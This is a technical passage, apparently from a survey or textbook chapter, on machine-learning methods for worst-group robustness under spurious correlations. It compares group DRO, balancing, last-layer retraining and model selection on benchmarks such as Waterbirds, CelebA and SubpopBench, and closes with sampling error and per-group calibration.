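Balancing the classes in Waterbirds leaves the shortcut in place, since 95% of each kind of bird still has the matching background. Class subsampling also cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and they attribute the drop to this cut. Class subsampling helped on CelebA, where the larger class, non-blond people, contains no small group. Discarding some of that class raises blond men's share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9% without removing any blond men.

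Discarding and resampling also differ in long training runs. Unlike fixed weights, discarding can change the max-margin solution, because it may remove the examples that determine the margin. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that equalising group sizes by discarding examples can lower a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the features have heavy tails. A larger group then tends to contain more extreme examples, which strongly influence the boundary.

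LaBonte and colleagues think that class resampling collapses in long runs because the network overfits the small group within the small class. On CelebA, resampling shows the network each blond man 3.4 times as often as ERM does. Their alternative, *mixture balancing*, discards part of the larger class and then resamples the remaining data. It beat subsampling, resampling and loss weighting on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling.

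### When fixed weights give the robust solution

Balancing by group minimises $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$ with equal weights $q_g$, while group DRO searches for the worst weights during training. If the losses are convex and the sets of models and weights are convex and compact, the order of the two searches doesn't matter:

$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_gq_gL_g(\theta)=\max_q\min_\theta\sum_gq_gL_g(\theta).$$

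Let $q^*$ be the weights that solve the right-hand side. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the robust solution is then among the minimisers of the loss weighted by $q^*$.

These weights need not be equal. Suppose a model with one parameter has a loss of $\theta^2$ on group A and $(\theta-1)^2+0.2$ on group B, where the 0.2 comes from noise that no model can remove. Equal weights give $\theta=0.5$, with losses of 0.25 and 0.45. Weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B give the robust solution, $\theta=0.6$, where both losses are 0.36.

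Even the right weights may not lead to the robust solution, because the weighted loss can have several minimisers. If two groups have losses $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, their equally weighted average is 0.5 for every $\theta$. Training could stop at $\theta=0$, where one group has a loss of 1, although the robust solution is $\theta=0.5$.

Without convexity, there may be no weights that make weighted training select the robust model, as in the two-point counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues. In a simplified version with three candidate models, let the losses on the two points be 0 and 1 for the first model, 1 and 0 for the second, and 0.6 and 0.6 for the third. The third model is the robust one because its worst loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for the others. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted losses are $1-w$, $w$ and 0.6. At least one of the first two is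 always at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the third model.

Słowik and Bottou show that for differentiable losses, at any local minimum of the group DRO problem, some weighting of the groups makes their gradients cancel. Otherwise, a small step in some direction would lower every group's loss, including the largest. However, the weighted loss may have a maximum rather than a minimum there. In their example, the losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny term that gives each a minimum. The robust solution is $w=0$, where both losses are 0.76. At $w=2$ they are about 1.00 and −0.76, so their average has fallen to 0.12 while the worst loss has risen.

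They suspect that overparameterisation often removes this problem, because the loss surface of a large network has little negative curvature in the regions that training usually reaches. But when a network fits every example, its training loss vanishes, which is a separate problem.

Their converse result does not require convexity. Any local minimum of a weighted loss is also a local minimum of group DRO when each baseline $r_g$ is set to that model's loss on group $g$. In the example with groups A and B, choosing equal weights therefore amounts to treating a loss of 0.45 on B as equivalent to a loss of 0.25 on A.

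### Simple balancing against group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues compared the four balancing methods with ERM, *Just Train Twice* and group DRO, using ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset, with five runs per setting. They selected models by worst-group validation accuracy, so even the methods that train without group labels needed those labels for validation. The last column shows how many points the average dropped when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping.

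| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Drop with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 9.9 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 8.5 |
| Class resampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 6.5 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 |
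| Group resampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12.0 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 |

Group DRO's lead over group subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Group subsampling also needs little regularisation, and its median time per epoch was 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO.

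On MultiNLI, only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so the shortcut helps on few of them. Group subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that discarding the rest loses more accuracy than removing such a mild correlation gains, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights more flexibly.

Resampling with very early stopping has a similar cost, because the network hasn't yet seen much of the majority data. After one epoch of group resampling on CelebA, it has seen only about 44% of the non-blond photographs, but each blond man about 29 times. (Idrissi and colleagues give the 44% for three epochs, but their formula gives it for one.)

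A network trained on only 224 Waterbirds photographs does surprisingly well. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining data. Experiments on the last layer suggest that how much the network learned in pretraining also matters.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ERM learns good features and then weights them badly. Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), corrects only the weighting:

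1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Run a smaller dataset with group labels, usually the validation set, through the network and store the inputs to the final layer.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
4. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and sets many of them to zero.
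5. Repeat the third and fourth steps ten times with different random subsets, and average the weights.

The only hyperparameter is the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on one half of the validation set and testing on the other, then refit on the whole set.

To check whether ERM learns about the bird, they trained ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths and tested each model on images with and without backgrounds.

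| Backgrounds matching the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds once the background was removed. But all these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which already teaches a network a lot about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on pairs of images, one easy and one hard, where only the hard image determined the label. When the easy image always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer recovered most of the accuracy when the hard image was a digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. With 1% or 5% of the pairs mismatched, it worked in all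 three cases.

On the standard benchmarks, DFR is close to group DRO, although it uses group labels only from the validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because DFR trains on data that group DRO uses only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has about 130 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such data should train on it.

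Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then tested whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After DFR retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ERM after this step. DFR also repaired many group DRO networks that had trained for too long, but it did not improve the best ones. Group DRO's benefit therefore seems to come mostly from how it trains the last layer.

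The choice of pretrained network mattered more. A ResNet50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, and a larger network, ConvNext Large, reached 94%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

A new last layer can't supply features that the network lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects. Retraining the last layer on images without their natural texture raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) applied DFR to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains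 susceptible to spurious correlations.

Last-layer retraining can also work without group labels for training. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), retraining on held-out data with balanced classes reached 94% of DFR's performance on average over four datasets, compared with 76% without class balancing. Holding out 5% of the training data for this step raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM on all the data.

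### Guessing the minority group

Other methods use a first model's mistakes to guess which examples belong to a minority group. One of them, *Just Train Twice*, requires the developer to choose when to stop training the first model and how many extra copies of the examples it misclassified to add to the second model's training data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, the method's average worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points. ERM lost 15.6 points and group subsampling lost 10.4.

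*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), retrains only the last layer. It holds out part of the training data, because a network that fits its training examples makes too few mistakes on them to be informative. If $p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the true label of held-out example $i$, and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples with that label, the weight of the example is

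$$w_i\propto\frac{e^{-\gamma p_i}}{n_{y_i}} .$$

With $\gamma=0$, the weighting only balances the classes. With $\gamma=4.4$, an example with $p_i=0.1$ gets 34 times the weight of one from the same class with $p_i=0.9$. In one illustration, this value gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, fairly close to equal shares. Choosing $\gamma$ well still requires some validation data with group labels.

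*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents NSF, a method that estimates which examples are in the minority from how the examples cluster. NSF computes the average features of each class and treats an example as a minority example if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. It then learns a rescaling of the features that moves the minority and majority examples of a class towards their midpoint, and retrains the classifier with equal numbers of each.

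The grouping works only if the shortcut is strong. In a simplified model, a share $\rho$ of examples has a spurious attribute that matches the label, and the spurious feature is $B$ times as large as the real one. The grouping is correct if $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$. At $\rho=0.95$, $B$ must be above about 1.05, but at $\rho=0.6$ it must be above about 2.2.

NSF and group DRO both averaged 82.0% worst-group accuracy over the four standard datasets. NSF matched group DRO only because of CivilComments, where it scored 79.5% and group DRO 69.9%. On the other three, NSF averaged 82.8% and group DRO 86.0%. On chest X-rays, NSF reached 70.2%, group DRO 74.5% and ERM 31.2%. Li and colleagues list *Just Train Twice* and AFR, like NSF, as needing no group labels for validation, but the *Just Train Twice* scores they report match those that Kirichenko and colleagues list as tuned with such labels.

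### When the group labels are wrong

Guessing the groups can work better than using group labels if the labels are unreliable. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) study balancing when a share $p$ of the attribute labels is wrong.

Suppose two minority groups each make up 2% of the data and two majority groups each make up 48%. If 10% of the attribute labels are wrong, the examples labelled as belonging to each minority group include 1.8% of the data that truly belongs to it and 4.8% that belongs to the majority group of the same class, so nearly three quarters of them are mislabelled. After group subsampling, each true minority group makes up about 7% of the data instead of 25%. Stromberg and colleagues prove for a simplified model that subsampling and weighting lose the same amount of worst-group accuracy as label noise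 increases, and that neither is better than ERM when 50% of the attribute labels are wrong.

The paper's own method, RAD-UW, ignores the attribute labels. It fits a linear classifier with a very strong L1 penalty to the network's features, assuming that this classifier will use mainly the shortcut. It then fits a second classifier with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. With 10% noise, RAD-UW matched or beat group balancing on CelebA, MultiNLI and coloured digits, and on MultiNLI it already matched group balancing at 5%. Noise made little difference on Waterbirds because the data for retraining the last layer already had balanced backgrounds.

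When the group labels were correct, RAD-UW lost little worst-group accuracy by ignoring them. But it still needs a clean validation set with group labels to tune both penalties and the extra weight. Like *Just Train Twice*, it also depends on correct class labels.

### Deciding which data to collect

If a developer can collect more data, making all the groups equal in size can take more new data than is needed to remove the spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, the background stops predicting the bird when water is equally common behind landbirds and waterbirds. Adding 1,739 landbirds on water and 1,867 waterbirds on land would achieve this with 3,606 new photographs, although landbirds would still outnumber waterbirds. Bringing every group up to 3,498 photographs would take 9,197 new ones.

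Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, study this question with a model in which each group's features follow a normal distribution. They calculated the average of the four group accuracies for 117,649 mixtures of groups. The average was 92.1% with equal groups and at least 91.8% for a tenth of the mixtures, so many unequal mixtures are nearly as good.

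Pan and colleagues also derive the direction in which changing the mixture raises this average fastest. The calculation needs the current group sizes and estimates of how easily the network can separate the labels and the attributes. In experiments with ResNet50 and BERT on four datasets, following this direction improved accuracy faster than moving towards equal groups. They chose the three starting mixtures because the two directions differed at those points, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

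The same idea can guide resampling. On one Waterbirds variant, resampling to equal groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, while resampling to the paper's recommended mixture gave 54.1%. The paper's subsampling result for equal groups can't be right as printed, because the average group accuracy (77.7%) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (83.7%). The recommended direction also targets the average over groups, and the paper doesn't prove that it improves the worst group in general.

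### When group DRO is worth the extra tuning

A developer with group labels should first try DFR and group subsampling, then check each group's validation accuracy. Group DRO is worth trying if most of the training data has reliable group labels and the balanced models still do clearly worse on some groups than on others. In that case, equal weights are probably wrong, and group DRO can search for better ones. Group DRO is also worth trying when balancing would discard most of the data to remove a mild correlation, as on MultiNLI.

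If accuracy is similarly low in all groups, a better pretrained network or more data is likely to help more than a new objective. If more than 5–10% of the attribute labels may be wrong, a method that doesn't use them is safer, and labelling effort is better spent on a clean validation set.

Group DRO is worth keeping only if its lead exceeds the noise in the validation result. With 130 validation photographs in the worst group and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 2.6 points, so a lead of one or two points doesn't justify the extra tuning.

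## Choosing hyperparameters and comparing methods on benchmarks

ERM with a ResNet50 reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA in Sagawa and colleagues' standard runs and 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. The main difference was the tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. This 39-point gap is nearly as large as group DRO's 41-point lead over ERM in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) report that a poor choice of settings can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, even within carefully chosen ranges.

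### What a developer can tune with and without group labels

The options depend on which parts of the data have group labels.

| Group labels in | Training methods | Guide for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation data | All, including group DRO and group balancing | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| Validation data only | ERM, CVaR and other methods without groups; last-layer retraining on the validation data | Worst-group accuracy on validation examples kept out of fitting |
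| Neither | Methods without groups, or group methods with the classes as groups | Worst-class validation accuracy |

If both the training and validation sets have group labels, a developer can tune the L2 penalty, the stopping time and the group-size adjustment in group DRO for worst-group validation accuracy. If only the validation set has them, the developer can still use that metric to tune the tail fraction in CVaR training or the number of extra copies in *Just Train Twice*. A developer who also fits a last layer to the validation data has to hold some of it out from the fit. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reserves half of the validation set for selection and tuning.

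Papers often describe a method as needing no group labels when it only avoids using them in training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists which labels each baseline uses at each stage, then selects the final checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy. This treats the methods equally, but the scores overstate the accuracy that a developer without group labels should expect.

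### Selecting a model without group labels

Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group test accuracy different stopping rules lose on six datasets, compared with an oracle that always stops at the best possible point. The table shows the loss in percentage points for three of the datasets and the average over all six. CheXpert is a chest X-ray dataset whose smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images.

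| Stop at the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class F1 (combines precision and recall) | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Overall accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing hyperparameters when one class is rare, because a model can neglect that class and still score well. Such a model scores poorly on worst-class accuracy. When Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy throughout their benchmark, worst-group accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average.

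The rule is less reliable when a shortcut predicts both classes equally well. With Waterbirds' training proportions, a classifier that uses only the background still gets 95% of each class right. It would get only 50% of each class right on the standard validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced. The rule works there because someone used the background labels to build the set. Of the six datasets in the stopping test, only MetaShift has a spurious correlation without another kind of shift, and the choice of rule hardly matters on it. The evidence for worst-class accuracy is therefore stronger for class imbalance than for spurious correlations.

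### SubpopBench

In 2023, Yang and colleagues used their benchmark, SubpopBench, to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets: six of images, two of general text and four from medicine. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, selected the best on validation data and retrained with that setting using three random seeds. Their main results use no group labels for training or validation, so group DRO and DFR treat each class as a group.

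The next table gives average worst-group accuracy. Its second column leaves out CheXpert, where ERM reached only 41.7% and group DRO 74.7%.

| Method | All 12 datasets | Without CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | 61.5% |
| CVaR | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| Focal loss | 57.9% | 59.3% |
| Mixup | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Class resampling | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| DFR | 66.2% | 65.4% |

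CheXpert accounts for 60% of group DRO's total gain over ERM. Without CheXpert, its lead over ERM shrinks from 4.6 to 2.0 points, and class resampling does about as well. CVaR training gained 6 points over ERM on Waterbirds but lost 18 on MultiNLI and 15 on a dataset of clinical notes, so its poor average comes mainly from large drops on a few datasets.

DFR's best result was 89.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM. CRT, which also refits the classifier with balanced classes, reached only 76.3%. DFR probably did better because it refits on validation data, which in Waterbirds has balanced backgrounds. Balancing the classes of that set removes the shortcut even without background labels, but a developer whose validation data resemble the training data wouldn't get this benefit.

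### Why the gains stop at unseen attributes

To find out where the gains come from, Yang and colleagues trained the features and the final classifier separately, each with or without balancing. They grouped the datasets by their dominant kind of shift and measured the percentage-point change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Dominant shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
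| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gains under spurious correlation and class imbalance fit Kirichenko and colleagues' view that ERM learns useful features but weights them badly. When an attribute is absent from the training data, there are no examples of it for balancing to emphasise, and the network may also lack the features to recognise it.

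Some of the methods also could not differ from ERM in these tests. Weighting the classes gave exactly ERM's accuracy on Living17 (27.7%) and ImageNetBG (76.8%), two image datasets that test unseen attributes. This is expected if the classes are the same size, because every example then gets the same weight.

Better pretraining may help more in such cases. Yang and colleagues consistently and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on image data by replacing the usual ImageNet pretraining with larger and more varied collections. They don't report the gains separately for unseen attributes, though a larger collection is more likely to contain the missing types.

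### Worst-group accuracy against precision

Across Yang and colleagues' models, as worst-group accuracy rose, accuracy on a group-balanced test set also rose, but the lowest precision for any class fell almost linearly.

Changing the decision threshold is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk score, and the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill.

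| Threshold | Ill patients found | Healthy patients wrongly flagged | Worst-group accuracy | Precision for "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 50% | 71% |
| 1 | 84 | 143 | 84% | 37% |

Lowering the threshold raises worst-group accuracy by 34 points, although the model is no better at distinguishing ill patients from the rest. Balancing the classes during training has a similar effect, since it makes the model predict the rare class more often. Before crediting a robust method with such a gain, a developer should try ERM with a threshold chosen for worst-group validation accuracy. The developer should also measure precision on data with realistic class proportions, because at the lower threshold it would be 84% if half of the patients were ill.

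### Comparisons from 2026

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests methods with much less data than the older benchmarks. It uses nine versions of five image datasets. Eight have only 1,000 images for training and validation, with eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. For each version, the study trains a ResNet18 from scratch with ERM and then tries to correct the model.

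Three of the correction methods come from research on explaining a model's decisions. P-ClArC removes from the network's features the direction that represents the spurious attribute, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's prediction, has a teacher check them, and retrains on those that expose a shortcut. The results below are the study's worst-group accuracies averaged over the nine versions.

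| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3% |
| DFR | 35.8% |
| P-ClArC | 47.9% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 63.4% |

The set-up puts DFR and group DRO at a disadvantage. The study applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ERM training, and seven of the nine classified every training image correctly, so there was little loss left to reduce. DFR refitted the last layer on training images instead of new ones, usually 32 of them. On the only dataset with a larger balanced subset, 93 images per group, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 70.8%. CFKD used a teacher trained on data with equal groups. The teacher stands in for a human expert, but the other methods had no equivalent.

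Model selection was unreliable with so few validation images. For P-ClArC on one version of CelebA, validation accuracy was highest with the correction placed after the first layer, while test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. Some versions have a total of four validation images across two minority groups. If errors were independent, about six of 100 models with 50% accuracy on these groups would get all four images right, while a model with 90% accuracy would get at least one wrong about a third of the time. The study suggests that group DRO and DFR were less affected because they had fewer settings to search.

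Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared methods on text from several sources, with tasks such as detecting mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes. The label was about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the test data reversed this. They tuned each method by worst-group validation accuracy and trained it with five seeds. Across three datasets, worst-group test accuracy averaged 57% for both ERM and group DRO, 60% for DFR, 64% when they repeated examples from the smaller groups and 65% when they discarded examples from the larger ones.

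The group DRO result needs some caution because Tan and colleagues probably measured worst-group accuracy over groups defined by source alone. They found that this accuracy changed almost linearly with the strength of the link between source and label in the test data. If each group had combined one source with one label, changing the group proportions would not have changed the accuracy within each group, apart from noise. If group DRO also used source-only groups, its tie with ERM is unsurprising, since Zhou and colleagues saw much the same when they used dialects as groups without the labels.

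Tan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on data like the training set was a poor guide to accuracy after the shift. Even with the checkpoint that did best on the shifted data, ERM's accuracy there stayed well below its accuracy on data like the training set. They recommend building several test sets that vary the link between source and label, and plotting accuracy against the strength of the link. In their experiments, a straight line explained 86% to 97% of the variation in accuracy.

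### Newer selection rules

A developer using last-layer retraining can choose a network before or after refitting its final layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, argue for choosing afterwards. They compared four ways of training the features on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. The differences before refitting are therefore a poor guide to the final model's accuracy. On CelebA, refitting a single saved network gave 86.9%, while refitting several and keeping the best gave 89.3%.

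They fit the new layers to the whole validation set and then rank the networks by accuracy on the same set. This favours layers that overfit the set, and so could lead to the wrong choice of network. Ranking by cross-validated accuracy would avoid this with little extra computation.

Wang and colleagues also compared refitting on validation data with refitting on training data. On Waterbirds, validation data gave 92.5% and training data gave 73.8%. On CelebA, whose smallest training group is about 25 times as large, the figures were 89.4% and 87.6%. This supports the view that DFR did poorly in the reproducibility study partly because it had to reuse a few training images.

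*SpurCon* (2026), a paper on medical images, ranks settings by a combination of high worst-group accuracy, stability across random seeds and competitive average accuracy. A setting is then less likely to rank first because of one lucky run, but each setting needs several runs.

With very little data, tuning for average loss may work better than tuning for worst-group loss. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tests this on simulated data designed so that the settings with the lowest total loss differ from those with the lowest worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group lowered worst-group loss. With 260, it could lead to a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss, because the worst-group estimate was so noisy. In the usual shortcut problem, average accuracy favours models that use the shortcut, so collecting more validation examples from the small groups is safer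 than relying on the average.

### Are the standard datasets too easy?

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and four groups, and their spurious attributes are easy to learn early in training. Joshi and colleagues built two image datasets with four classes each, SpuCoAnimals with 8 groups and SpuCoSun with 16. They trained more than 5,000 models on these and three older datasets to compare eight methods with ERM. All the methods performed poorly when there were more groups or classes. With more classes, it was also harder to raise worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy.

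SpuCoSun has two versions, one with a more varied spurious feature that networks learn more slowly. With the slower feature, worst-group accuracy fell from 63.5% to 55.8% for *Just Train Twice* and from 66.3% to 62.2% for SPARE, which also infers the groups. Both methods look for signs of the shortcut in a first model, and these signs are less clear if the model learns the shortcut later. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.9% when balancing with the true groups, so the slower feature doesn't make the whole task harder. It also rose slightly for EIIL, another method that infers groups, from 64.4% to 65.9%.

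Tuning such a method takes a lot of computation because each setting requires inferring the groups and then training a second model. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the quality of the inferred groups directly and training the second model only for the best ones. They estimate that this reduces the computation needed for selection by a factor of about 100.

For tabular data, a comparison should include tree ensembles such as gradient-boosted trees. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) found that they performed well on the worst group and were significantly less sensitive to hyperparameters than the other models it tested. The paper recommends them as a default but doesn't identify why they do well, and the reason may be that trees do well on tabular data in general. It defines groups by combinations of attributes such as race and gender, without the label, so its results don't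 show that trees ignore shortcuts.

### The main methods side by side

The table below lists worst-group accuracies on three standard datasets. The first five rows come from SubpopBench and share one protocol. The next five are published results collected by Wang and colleagues, and their protocols differ. A dash means there seems to be no comparable number.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
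|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| CVaR | None | 75.5% | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| Class resampling | None | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% |
| Group DRO on classes | None | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| DFR on classes | None | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% |
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation, for selection | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| DFR | Validation, for fitting and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
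| Group resampling | Training; validation for selection | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Training; validation for selection | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Wasserstein set within each group | Training; validation for selection | 90.8% | 90.4% | – |
| KL on single examples | None | – | – | – |
| Plain Wasserstein set | None | – | – | – |

The row for Wasserstein sets within groups comes from the work on hierarchical ambiguity sets. SubpopBench includes neither KL nor Wasserstein training. Hu et al. and Fidon et al. ran their KL experiments on other tasks. The results for the plain Wasserstein set are on shifted versions of Waterbirds and CelebA rather than the standard ones.

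The two ERM rows differ by up to 11 points, so small differences between the two halves of the table mean little. Group labels clearly help on CelebA, where group DRO scores about 21 points higher with them, although different tuning may explain some of that gap.

### Sampling error on a small test group

If a model's accuracy on a group of $n$ test examples is $p$, the standard error is approximately

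$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

One CelebA test set in the reproducibility study has 165 blond men. On the version with one minority group, group DRO classified 43.0% of them correctly, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.43\times0.57/165}=0.039$, or 3.9 percentage points. A rough 95% interval of about two standard errors either way is 35% to 51%. DFR classified 41.8% correctly on the same test, two fewer photographs than group DRO.

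At 89% accuracy, the standard error for a group of this size is still 2.4 points. Several differences between leading methods on CelebA are smaller than that. The spread between training runs doesn't include this uncertainty, and more random seeds can't reduce it, because every run uses the same test photographs.

When two models share a test set, a paired comparison is more precise. Let $b$ be the number of examples that only the first model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

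$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

If $b=20$, $c=8$ and $n=165$, the first model leads by 7.3 points with a standard error of 3.2. Treating the two scores as independent would raise the standard error to about 5 points and make the lead look much less certain. Readers can make the paired comparison when authors publish each model's predictions.

Taking the minimum over groups also biases the score downwards. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in every group, and each group has 100 test examples, so the standard error in each group is 4 points. The lowest of four measured accuracies will average about 76%, and the lowest of 16 about 73%. A dataset with more groups can therefore seem harder just because there are more chances for a low score.

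NICO++ in SubpopBench may be an extreme case. It has 60 classes and six settings, so its 17,483 test images average 49 for each of the 360 possible groups. CRT scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs and class weighting exactly 25.0%, which suggests that the worst groups contained only a few images. A developer with such data should report the size of the worst group next to its accuracy, and combine very small groups before comparing methods.

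## Calibration and coverage within each group

A classifier's average confidence can match its overall accuracy but differ from its accuracy in every group. Suppose a model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.80 on every photograph. It is right on 85% of land photographs, which make up three quarters of the data, and 65% of water photographs. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 65% = 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is overconfident by 15 points on water and underconfident by 5 points on land. These errors cancel only at this mix of photographs. If half the photographs showed water, accuracy would be 75% and the same model would have an ECE of 5 points.

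Computing ECE separately for each group reveals the problem, but the score is unreliable for small groups because it adds up absolute differences. If a group's 100 photographs are spread evenly over ten bins and the true accuracy is about 80%, chance alone moves a bin's measured accuracy by about 10 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 10 points. A simpler measure is the group's average confidence minus its accuracy. For 100 photographs it has a standard error of about 4 points, and its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

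Calibration also needs different groups from worst-group accuracy. Probabilities should be calibrated within each background, not within each combination of bird and background. If 100 land photographs look alike to the model and 90 show landbirds, the best prediction for each is "landbird" with a probability of 0.90, which is perfectly calibrated across the 100. The model is then right on every landbird and wrong on every waterbird, so it is underconfident by 10 points on the landbirds and overconfident by 90 points on the waterbirds. A large calibration gap on waterbirds on land is still a warning sign, but no model can bring it to zero without recognising the birds better.

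### Correcting the odds after balanced training

Balanced training makes a model's probabilities reflect the balanced class frequencies rather than those where the model is used. Suppose a model trained as if half of all patients had a disease gives a patient a probability of 0.80. If only a tenth of the patients it is used on have the disease, that probability should be read as about 0.31.

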